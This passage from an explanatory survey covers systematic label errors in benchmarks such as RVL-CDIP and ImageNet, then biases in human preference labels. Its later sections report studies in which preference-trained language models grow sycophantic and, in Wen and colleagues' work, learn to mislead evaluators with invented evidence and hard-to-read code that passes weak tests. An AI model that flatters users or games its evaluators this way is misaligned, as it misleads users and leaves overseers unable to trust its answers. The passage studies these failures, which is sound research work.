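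### How the models learned the errors

The reviewers could assign a different, correct category to 1,166 of the test pages. LayoutLMv3 reproduced the original wrong label on 75.8% of these pages and predicted the correct one on only 15.7%.

The identification code stamped on about 92% of the pages during the litigation was one of the features that made the errors predictable. Documents with neighbouring codes tend to share a category, and Larson and Leach predicted the label with 69% accuracy from the codes alone. When they erased the codes from the test pages, the image models' accuracy fell by 11.6 to 18.3 percentage points on pages that had a doubtful label or fitted no single category, but by only 2.2 to 3.6 points on the other pages. The models had used the codes mostly to reproduce labels that the rest of the page did not support, much as the model in the example used the letterhead.

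The dataset also contains placeholder pages with the words "image not available online". Larson and Leach found the phrase "image not available" on 494 pages, 375 of them labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers they had trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set, including 11 that had other labels. These predictions were all wrong, because the pages belong to none of the 16 categories.

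These errors lowered accuracy outside the benchmark. Larson and Leach retrained LayoutLMv3 on the corrected labels and tested it on 1,002 documents from other sources, most of them more recent. Its accuracy rose from 83.7% to 97.2%. Almost all of the gain came from handwritten pages, where models trained on the original labels had been right only 16% to 31% of the time and the retrained models were right 93% of the time. On the benchmark's test set, the same correction raised measured accuracy by only 2.7 points.

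### Why a score of 98.8% is too high

The best published accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, from a model called LayoutLLM, which means it disagreed with the label on about 480 of the 40,000 test pages. The review found 4,317 definite label errors in the test set. Even if all 480 disagreements were on wrong labels, LayoutLLM would still have reproduced the other 3,837, or 89%. If its disagreements were spread evenly over all pages, it would have reproduced nearly 99% of the wrong labels.

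This figure includes pages with no correct category, where any answer would be wrong, and pages with several valid categories, where matching the label is reasonable. For the 1,166 pages that clearly belonged in another category, we can only be sure that LayoutLLM matched at least 686 of the wrong labels (59%). A model that put all 1,166 pages in the correct category could score at most 97.1% on the original labels, and LayoutLLM scored higher than that.

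The model may have matched some of the wrong labels because it was trained on close copies of the same pages. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages had a close copy in the training set, such as a second scan or the same form with different details. If the copy has the same wrong label, a model can match that label by memorising the copy, without learning any general habit of the people who assigned the labels.

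Duplicates could also weaken confident learning, because a prediction is not held out if the model trained on a near-copy of the page, but they can't explain most of its failure here. Only 28.1% of the pages with wrong or unsure labels had a detected duplicate. Even if confident learning missed every error on those pages, the best of the eleven models would have found only 22.8 out of every 71.9 errors on the others, or about 32%. The duplicate search missed roughly one pair in six, but allowing for that changes the result only slightly.

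Confident learning found 11.1% to 26.1% of the errors on pages that had a correct category, hardly better than the 10.3% to 22.3% it found on pages that fit none of the categories. The method is not designed for pages that fit no category, but this seems to explain little of its poor performance. Its theory assumes that every example has a true class among those on offer. An ideal model would be uncertain about a page that fits none of them, and the method leaves such pages out of its counts.

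The 10.5% figure also depends on criteria that Larson and Leach wrote years after the original indexers assigned the labels. They acknowledge that another team would draw some boundaries differently, above all between letters and memos. On a sample of 1,500 documents, their reviewers reached an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That agreement is substantial but leaves room for dispute. Some of the "wrong" labels may follow a convention that the indexers applied deliberately and never wrote down.

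The criteria could also hide errors, because Larson and Leach based them partly on the existing labels. For example, scanned cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages reviewed and 3.8% of the invoices, so the criteria assign cheques to "budget". If the original indexers had consistently put a type of document in an odd category, this procedure would tend to treat that category as correct. The project lead also rechecked only a sample of the labels that reviewers had accepted, so the review probably missed more errors than it falsely reported.

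Larson and Leach present the idea that confident learning fails on systematic errors as a hypothesis with good support from one dataset. The letterhead example gives a reason to expect the same failure on other datasets, but how badly it fails will depend on how many of a dataset's errors follow a feature the model can use.

### Newer detectors

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, break detectors down into three interchangeable parts: the source of the predictions (held-out, or from a model that trained on the example itself), the measure of conflict between prediction and label, and the method of combining measurements from different stages of training. They let each detector flag exactly as many examples as there are wrong labels, then measure the share of wrong labels it misses.

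The combination that did best in most tests needs only one training run. It averages the probabilities the model gives each example's possible classes throughout training, then compares the label's score with that of the strongest competing class. Using held-out predictions did not consistently help, and it made most methods other than confident learning perform worse.

A model can help find wrong labels in its own training data because networks usually learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, the model still classifies a stray letter labelled "memo" as a letter, and averaging its predictions over the whole run preserves some of that disagreement with the label. This helps less with a systematic error, which is itself a pattern. If 100 letters with one letterhead are all labelled "memo", the model may learn to link the letterhead to the label early, and its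 average prediction will then disagree little with the label.

Pickler and colleagues tested detectors on images and tables with both artificial and real-world errors. The real-world errors probably depend partly on the input, since people find some examples harder than others. But an overall ranking across datasets doesn't show which detector would find a mistake tied to one feature. In practice, developers also don't know how many errors there are. Larson and Leach's ranking of RVL-CDIP pages used the same generous rule, selecting as many pages as there were wrong or unsure labels, and still missed 60% to 65.5% of those labels.

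Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, take a different approach. Their "label-swap audit" works on a model that has already memorised its wrong labels, when its predictions no longer conflict with them. It uses the *gradient*, a list of how much each of the network's parameters would have to change, and in which direction, to fit an example's label better. Once the network has fitted a label, the gradient becomes very small, but the relative sizes of its entries still carry information. Li and colleagues therefore ignore the signs and divide the entries by their total:

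q(y) = |gradient for label y| / the sum of its absolute entries

They average these patterns over all examples with the same label to get a typical pattern μ_c for each class c. The fit of an example to a label y is then

m(y) = similarity of q(y) to μ_y − its greatest similarity to any other class's pattern

For each example, the audit finds the other class a whose typical pattern is closest, recalculates the gradient as if a were the label, and flags the example if m(a) is greater than m(y). A letter labelled as a memo has the content of a letter but the error signal of a memo, so it resembles neither group. Changing its label to "letter" makes the content and error signal agree.

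On the most error-prone human labels for CIFAR-10, 40% of which are wrong, the audit separated wrong from right labels with a score of 0.94 to 0.96 (guessing scores 0.5), even after the models had learned almost all the errors. The ordinary training loss and similar measures scored 0.73 to 0.76. Across eleven settings, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between the audit and confident learning on this score, but 94% of the audit's flags were right, compared with 85% of confident learning's. Confident learning estimated the number of wrong labels more accurately, averaging 93% of the true number against the audit's 74%. But it needed four extra training runs, which took about 23 minutes, while the audit took 14 seconds.

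Li and colleagues also changed 40% of the labels in each class of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, to the label of one fixed, similar class. The audit scored 0.935 and confident learning scored 0.691. This is encouraging for detecting consistent confusions between classes, but the errors depended only on the class, so no feature distinguished mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones in the same class.

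Their tests on human and web labels come closer to input-dependent errors. The audit found a smaller share of the errors where people tend to make the same mistakes. With human labels on CIFAR-100, it found 54% of the errors between unrelated classes but only 28% of those between classes in the same broader group. In another set of human labels, it found 39% of the errors on images that at least nine in ten annotators had classified correctly, and 11% to 18% of the errors on more confusing images.

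Even these tests provide little evidence about a mistake that dominates one kind of input. Zhu and colleagues estimated that most of the errors in the error-prone CIFAR-10 labels are of the kind that averages out. Li and colleagues describe no setting in which every example with a certain feature has the same wrong label, as in the letterhead case. The audit might still find such a group if the network's internal representations of the misfiled letters stayed closer to those of letters than to those of memos.

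A detector that could do this would also raise false alarms. RVL-CDIP labels a handwritten letter "handwritten" and not "letter", and Larson and Leach accept this as the dataset's convention. Handwritten letters therefore resemble other letters but consistently carry a different label, just like the letters with the company's letterhead. To tell the convention from the mistake, a developer has to know what the categories are supposed to mean.

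## Which models reproduce annotators' errors most

On RVL-CDIP, LayoutLMv3 matched the original labels more often than the ten other models and exposed the smallest share of those labels' errors. If this holds generally, a developer who picks the model with the highest test score may be choosing the one that best reproduces the annotators' mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found evidence of this among image classifiers in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, although how they chose their test images may explain part of the result.

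### Errors in ten benchmark datasets

Confident learning flagged suspicious labels in ten popular datasets. Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged example and chose the given label, the model's top alternative, both or neither. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the given label. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged examples.

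| Dataset | Content | Flagged examples confirmed as errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 20% | 0.54% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 88% | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 90% | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs, 256 classes | 19% | 1.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 73% | 3.90% |
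| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 54% | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 26% | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | doodles from an online game | 75% | 10.12% |

The average error rate is 3.3%. This is a minimum, because the workers saw only flagged examples. The three authors and an experienced labeller reviewed 1,934 images from ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, to find out how many errors the flags had missed. About half the images had been flagged, and the reviewers did not know which. They spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with the crowd workers' five.

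The reviewers found problems with 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Because confident learning had left 89% of ImageNet unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate for the whole set from 6% to nearly 20%. But in more than half of the unflagged images with problems, the given label and the alternative both fitted. Counting only images that the given label does not fit gives an implied error rate of about 9%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026) later relabelled all 50,000 images from scratch and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong.

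Labelling errors are unevenly spread across classes. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a review, done with ecologists, of 269 ImageNet classes that are mostly wild animals. The review found that 12% of the labels were wrong overall, but more than 90% were wrong in some classes.

### The reversed ranking

For 1,428 of the ImageNet errors, a majority of the crowd workers agreed on the alternative label. Northcutt and colleagues ran 34 ready-made ImageNet models on these images and scored each model against both the original wrong labels and the corrected ones. The models came from two software libraries, PyTorch and Keras, which appear in the table below.

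| Model | Gave the wrong label | Gave the corrected label | Rank on wrong labels | Rank on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large (Keras) | 19.6% | 66.3% | 1 | 29 |
| Xception (Keras) | 17.7% | 68.3% | 2 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% | 66.8% | 9 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% | 73.7% | 20 | 2 |
| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 11.1% | 59.0% | 31 | 34 |
| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 | 1 |

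The models that best matched the wrong labels tended to do worst on the corrected ones. NASNet-large is far larger than ResNet-18, but it gave the corrected label 16 percentage points less often and the wrong label 13 points more often, so most of the gap comes from repeating the annotators' errors. AlexNet, an old and weak model, matched both the wrong and the corrected labels poorly. A similar pattern appeared among 13 CIFAR-10 models, but that test had only 18 images.

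NASNet-large had the best score of all on these images' original labels, even though it had not trained on the images. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and then does worse on new ones. NASNet-large could predict the errors because annotators had made the same kinds of mistakes in the training and validation labels. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reproduced the effect deliberately by putting the same systematic errors into training and validation data, and the models still appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong.

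Northcutt and colleagues offered several explanations but did not test which is right. Large models may fit every pattern in the training labels, including patterns of error that small models can't capture. Researchers may also have chosen designs and settings that scored well on the validation set, which would favour models that match its mistakes. Or large models may be more sensitive to any difference between the training labels and the test labels. Retraining the same designs on corrected labels would help separate these explanations, because it would remove the label errors from training but keep the designs chosen for their old scores.

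On the full validation set, correcting the labels barely changed the ranking, because the 1,428 images make up only 2.9% of those with an agreed label. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 only when Northcutt and colleagues removed enough correctly labelled images to raise that share to about 9%. The ranking changed more when *RePOPE* (2025) corrected another benchmark, which tests whether models report objects that are not in a picture. Some of the highest-ranked models fell to the bottom, though this alone doesn't show that they had learned the annotators' errors.

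### How the choice of images affects the result

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 wrong labels, and models A and B each repeat half of them and give the correct answer for the other half. The models are equally good but fail on different sets of images. A developer who uses A to flag suspicious labels will find only the 500 errors that A did not repeat. On those 500 images, A is right every time, and B is right about half the time if its failures are independent of A's. A third model that closely resembled A would also score well, so a ranking based on these images would partly measure resemblance to A.

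Northcutt and colleagues flagged the ImageNet errors with a ResNet-50, and the corrected label was always that model's top alternative. A similar problem arises in medicine when researchers evaluate a new test against an imperfect older one. Retesting only the patients on whom the two tests disagree biases the estimates, and the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that experts typically advise against this.

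The detailed results suggest that something other than size affected the ranking. The PyTorch version of ResNet-50 came second on the corrected labels and the Keras version came 28th, although they have the same design. The twelve best models all came from PyTorch. The PyTorch models may have ranked higher because they resembled the model that did the flagging, or because the two libraries trained the models or prepared the images differently. The reversal disappeared when each model was allowed five guesses per image.

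Selecting images by disagreement also makes models seem to repeat errors less often than they do. The models in this test gave the wrong label for only 7% to 20% of the images. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), which used the complete relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, the median classifier repeated the wrong label on about 47% of all wrongly labelled images.

An earlier relabelling of ImageNet could also miss errors that models share. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) asked people to recheck an image only if at least one of six models disagreed with its label. It kept the other 25,111 labels unchecked, which would include any error that all six models had learned. The approach is still useful for finding errors. In Guo's results, 61% of the images where all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers disagreed with the label had a wrong label, compared with 11%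 of images overall.

### Newer models on fully relabelled images

The relabelling by Volkov and colleagues allows a fairer test because annotators examined every image, whether or not a model disagreed with its label. The study compares models trained on ImageNet's labels with two kinds of model not trained on them: image-text models, which match a picture to the most similar class name, and multimodal language models, which answer a written question about it. The table covers images that contain objects from only one ImageNet class.

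| Type of model | Accuracy where the original label was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet labels (4 models) | 94% to 97% | 36% to 37% |
| Image-text (3 models) | 93% to 94% | 43% to 44% |
| Multimodal language (3 models) | 77% to 81% | 46% |

The multimodal models went from well behind the models trained on ImageNet to about ten points ahead of them on the wrongly labelled images. If these images were merely harder, the models trained on ImageNet should still have done best on them. The result is consistent with those models having learned ImageNet's errors, although their wrong answers may not match the annotators'.

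Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had found a similar reversal on part of the same data. EVA-02, the most accurate of their 13 models on the original labels, came 12th on 1,894 wrongly labelled images, while the multimodal model InternVL3.5 rose from 11th to first. They also tested two versions of the image model DINOv3 on the wrongly labelled images. The version that compared images with labelled ImageNet training images classified about 27% correctly. A smaller version that used class names instead classified about 36% correctly.

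Exposure to the labels explains these results better than model size does. Some of the multimodal models are much larger than EVA-02 and still did better. Among the four ImageNet-trained models that Volkov and colleagues tested, EVA-02 was the most accurate overall and the least accurate on wrongly labelled images, though on those images it trailed the best of the four by only 1.2 points. This is a smaller version of the reversal Northcutt and colleagues reported. Burns and colleagues found the opposite trend when a weak model supplied the labels, with larger students copying fewer of its mistakes.

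The new labels may favour some models too. The annotators saw suggestions first from an image-text model and later from multimodal models. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to recheck difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the new label. The annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own about half the time. Either the first relabelling had missed many correct answers, or the suggestions influenced the annotators, or both.

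Models can also learn labelling habits that are not errors. Many ImageNet pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, and any of these would be a valid label. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original "desktop computer" label 29.9% of the time. Two of the best models of 2020 matched it 71.1% of the time, and VGG16, an older and weaker model, matched it 60.0% of the time. The better models had learned more about which object ImageNet's annotators would name. Among the less accurate half of the models they tested, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on their new labels, compared with only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

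A higher score on the original labels still usually means a better model. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, examined more than 900 models and found that severe errors made up a smaller share of the more accurate models' mistakes. Guo corrected the labels in part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an image-text model had failed to classify. About a third of those images had no correct label, yet none of the top ten models moved more than two places in the ranking after the correction.

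### Habits of individual question writers

ImageNet has too many annotators for anyone to trace a model's mistake back to one person. Geva and colleagues could do this for three collections of language questions because they knew who had written each question. They first gave a language model, BERT, the writer's identifier along with the question. Its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The rise from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA could have been chance.

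BERT could identify the top five writers of CommonsenseQA from the text alone, as it could OpenBookQA's most productive writer. Its scores for the five CommonsenseQA writers were between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. The scores stayed below 0.5 for the top five writers of MNLI, which had 380 writers and far more examples.

Geva and colleagues tested whether models do badly on an unfamiliar writer's questions because the questions are hard or because the writer is unfamiliar. They moved 10% to 30% of one writer's questions into the training data and removed the same number of other questions. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so much of the difficulty there came from unfamiliarity with the writer. Accuracy hardly changed in MNLI. They recommend testing models on questions from people who wrote none of the training data.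 *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) instead tries to use differences between annotators by giving models a representation of each one.

### Dialect and toxicity labels

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues studied how many annotators label tweets as offensive or abusive more often when they are in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. They examined two collections, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, that crowd workers had labelled, and used a word-based detector to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in the dialect. Tweets with higher estimates were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

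Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white Americans. These false-alarm rates leave out any harmless tweets that the annotators had labelled offensive. The classifier's overall accuracy was higher on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought it worked better for that dialect.

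The classifiers also showed this bias on tweets from other sources. In a collection of 56 million tweets, they were more than twice as likely to label a tweet offensive or abusive if it was in African American English. In another collection, where users had reported their race, they were 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American.

These comparisons assume that tweets are, on average, equally toxic across dialects, but there were no clean labels to confirm this. Sap and colleagues therefore tested whether annotators would change their judgments if they knew the dialect. Without that information, annotators judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. The share fell to 33.1% when the researchers named the dialect in the instructions, and to 30.1% when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race.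 Some annotators may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of them were white, so the experiment can't establish which ratings were right, but it does show that a few lines of instructions can shift thousands of labels in the same direction.

Switching to another dataset may not remove the bias. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found it in all of them, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Recruiting annotators of a different race may not help either. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist, but annotators' race made no difference to their ratings of these posts.

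In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) kept the original labels but trained their classifier to detect toxic language while suppressing signals of African American English. This substantially reduced false alarms on text in that dialect, with little loss of accuracy. But they could suppress the dialect only because earlier research had identified it as the feature behind the errors.

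## What human and AI raters reward by mistake

When a rater compares two responses, often neither is plainly wrong, so investigators can't find a bias by rechecking labels one at a time, as the reviewers of RVL-CDIP did. Instead, they can look for features that preferred responses share across thousands of comparisons, or change one feature of a response, such as its tone, and see how judgments change. Both approaches still need some clean labels, because confident and thorough answers are often correct, and a rater who prefers them for that reason isn't making a mistake.

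Some of the variation in preference labels is random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard, raters would have picked their usual favourite about 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is tiny. But even this much randomness would only bring a reward model's scores closer together, while a tendency that most raters share could change which response scores higher.

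### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues looked for such a tendency in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. Each feature φ was +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if response B did, and 0 if there was no difference. Sharma and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression:

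probability that the rater prefers A = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 50%. Each weight α measures how strongly a feature is associated with being preferred when the other features are equal. The regression was Bayesian, meaning it started from the assumption that every weight was probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive. It correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of comparisons left out of the fitting. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was correct about 72% of the time.

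Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the best predictors of which response a rater chose. This held when they varied the analysis, though it was not always the strongest predictor. But no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses. If agreement and truthfulness had equal weights, a response that agreed with the user instead of being truthful would gain nothing on average.

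The regression gives agreement one weight for all comparisons, so it can't show whether raters value agreement less when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested that case separately with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers without internet access chose between a response that corrected the user and explained the error, and a persuasive response that agreed with the user. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the test measured how well they could recognise a convincing falsehood, not how much people enjoy hearing that they are right.

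In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined both kinds of case in real preference data. They counted agreement as a failure only if the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. They used a language model to judge whether each claim was valid, then rate the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's verdicts matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples.

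They applied the grader to conversations from three datasets, using only those in which the user had made at least one claim. In HH-RLHF, which includes the helpfulness data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, crowd workers chose the response they would find more helpful if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on responses from different models. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses, and the researchers converted these choices into pairs.

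| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

If we leave out ties, raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. This preference is modest and similar to the one Sharma and colleagues found. The next table shows, in percentage points, how the gap varied with the type of claim.

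| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

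Much of raters' overall preference for agreement comes from cases where agreeing was reasonable. On moral claims in HH-RLHF, their preference for the more agreeable response fell from 14.7 points when the claim was contested to 3.4 when it was invalid, so these raters seem to have noticed when agreement was out of place rather than simply liking flattery. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response when the moral claim was invalid. The clearest sign of a systematic label error is on moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where the preference for agreement rose from 19.6 points for contested claims to 23.4 for invalid ones.

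The figures for individual kinds of claim are less certain than the overall gaps. Bhattacharjee and colleagues included any category with more than 100 comparisons, and in a category with only about 100, chance alone could move the gap by ten points or more. The +23.4 gap is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but the true value of the −2.3 gap could easily be zero.

It is also unclear why the datasets differ. Chatbot Arena's voters are the users themselves, so they may have enjoyed being agreed with. But the two responses they compare usually come from different models, and if the better model also tends to be more agreeable, voters who chose on quality would appear to reward agreement. The gap was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 versus 7.8 points), but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5).

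A model could learn sycophancy even from labels that are all correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will rightly prefer agreement, and the model may learn that agreement in general earns a reward. It would then agree with mistaken users too, especially if the data contain few of them. Relabelling would not help, because no label is wrong, but adding more cases in which the user needs correcting might.

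Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for sycophancy in training data without having a model grade the text. They used three small language models whose developers had published most of their training data. For each model, they measured the average difference in internal activity between paired answers that agreed and disagreed with a user's stated opinion, and used this difference as a "sycophancy direction". Adding this direction to the activity made two of the models clearly more sycophantic and had little effect on the third. In the preference data for all three, preferred responses scored higher along this direction than rejected ones.

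Other training data were also sycophantic. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning, and these answers are labels too. In two of the three cases they scored at least as high as the preference data, and every model was trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them as preference examples. The highest-scoring datasets contained many cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly measure tone. Yang and colleagues also found that most of the models' sycophancy was already present before preference training, so raters' choices can't be the whole explanation.

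### When there is no correct answer

Requests for personal advice rarely contain a claim that anyone can check. So *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a response protects the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in company. The researchers took 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets and used GPT-4o to check the preferred and rejected responses for four behaviours.

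Preferred responses offered significantly more emotional reassurance and used more indirect language, such as suggestions instead of instructions. They were no more likely to accept a questionable premise, or to offer only ways of coping when the user needed to change the situation. In *ELEPHANT* (2026), the published version of the study, Cheng, Yu and colleagues again found that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the differences were significant but small.

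Raters who prefer a warm reply may not be making a mistake. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy over several turns of conversation, separates empathy from giving way to the user and criticises ELEPHANT for counting warmth as sycophancy. Deliberately cold replies written for the paper passed ELEPHANT's checks, but most failed *FIGS*'s own test of whether a reply gave the user an appropriate amount of validation. A developer who treated every preference for warmth as a labelling error could end up training an assistant to be cold.

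### Confident answers

Factual errors are easier to check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, telling them to sound authoritative in some cases and unsure in others. Crowd workers then marked the factual errors, and were told to look up the facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves to provide clean labels. The table leaves out refusals.

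| Tone the model was told to use | Responses with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the three tones for accuracy in the reverse of the correct order. They reported about three times as many errors in cautious responses as in assertive ones, while the researchers found half as many errors in the cautious ones. Someone who relied on the workers' labels would wrongly conclude that the assertive responses were the most accurate.

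Cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims, which may explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why the workers reported more errors in them. The researchers' figures are rough, because the 300 responses covered five instructions, or about 60 each, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be chance. The difference between the workers' and researchers' figures for assertive responses is much too large to be chance.

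Raters' general impression of a response may influence their answers to specific questions about it. To test whether workers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response to a different prompt. The workers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant. They also reported more factual errors in them, although being off topic does not make a statement false.

Another group of workers rated responses from one to five by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors had little effect. When Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of responses, scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This figure alone doesn't show that tone raised the quality scores, because better responses may sound more assertive.

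A confident tone misled the workers in the same way, so comparing them with each other would not have exposed the problem. When several workers checked the same responses for factual errors, their agreement score was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues consider good.

The problem gets worse if the responses come from a model that has already learned what raters like. Wen and colleagues compared how evaluators judged a model's answers before and after the model's preference training. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one based on public votes in Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked programs.

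| Task and reward | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | Share of all judgments that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, public votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators' approval rates rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the models were trained, although the models had barely become more accurate. In one case the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, so reversing every verdict would have produced more accurate labels.

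Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking answers after the models were trained as before. They still used the full three minutes on reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model invented or selected evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests, which the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues trained models to give correct answers, the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused most of the change.

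The time limits probably contributed to the high error rates. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) says that raters under time pressure may fall back on superficial features, and that they judge a response with both strengths and weaknesses by whichever quality stands out. It recommends letting raters answer "unsure". That would remove some guesses from the data, but not the errors raters make when a response's confident tone convinces them.

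### Length and polish

The evidence on length is weaker, because a longer answer often contains more useful information. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until responses began to repeat themselves. They did not compare long and short versions with the same content, so we can't tell how much of the rise was a mistake. Wen and colleagues summarise stronger evidence from Singhal and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on a reward learned from votes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The model's responses became longer but worse.

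*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of polish. Participants compared a person's annotations of ableist language with those of an AI system. When they judged the annotations sentence by sentence, they agreed with the person and the AI about equally often. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's annotations, 23.4% preferred the person's, and the rest had no preference. The researchers suggest that the AI's annotations seemed more coherent and better formatted.

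Raters make a systematic error when they let presentation outweigh a difference in accuracy, as some of the programmers studied by Kabir and colleagues seem to have done. Preferring the better-presented of two equally accurate answers is reasonable, but those comparisons can still train a reward model to score polished answers higher, and it may then do so even when the answers differ in accuracy.

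### Rubrics for AI judges

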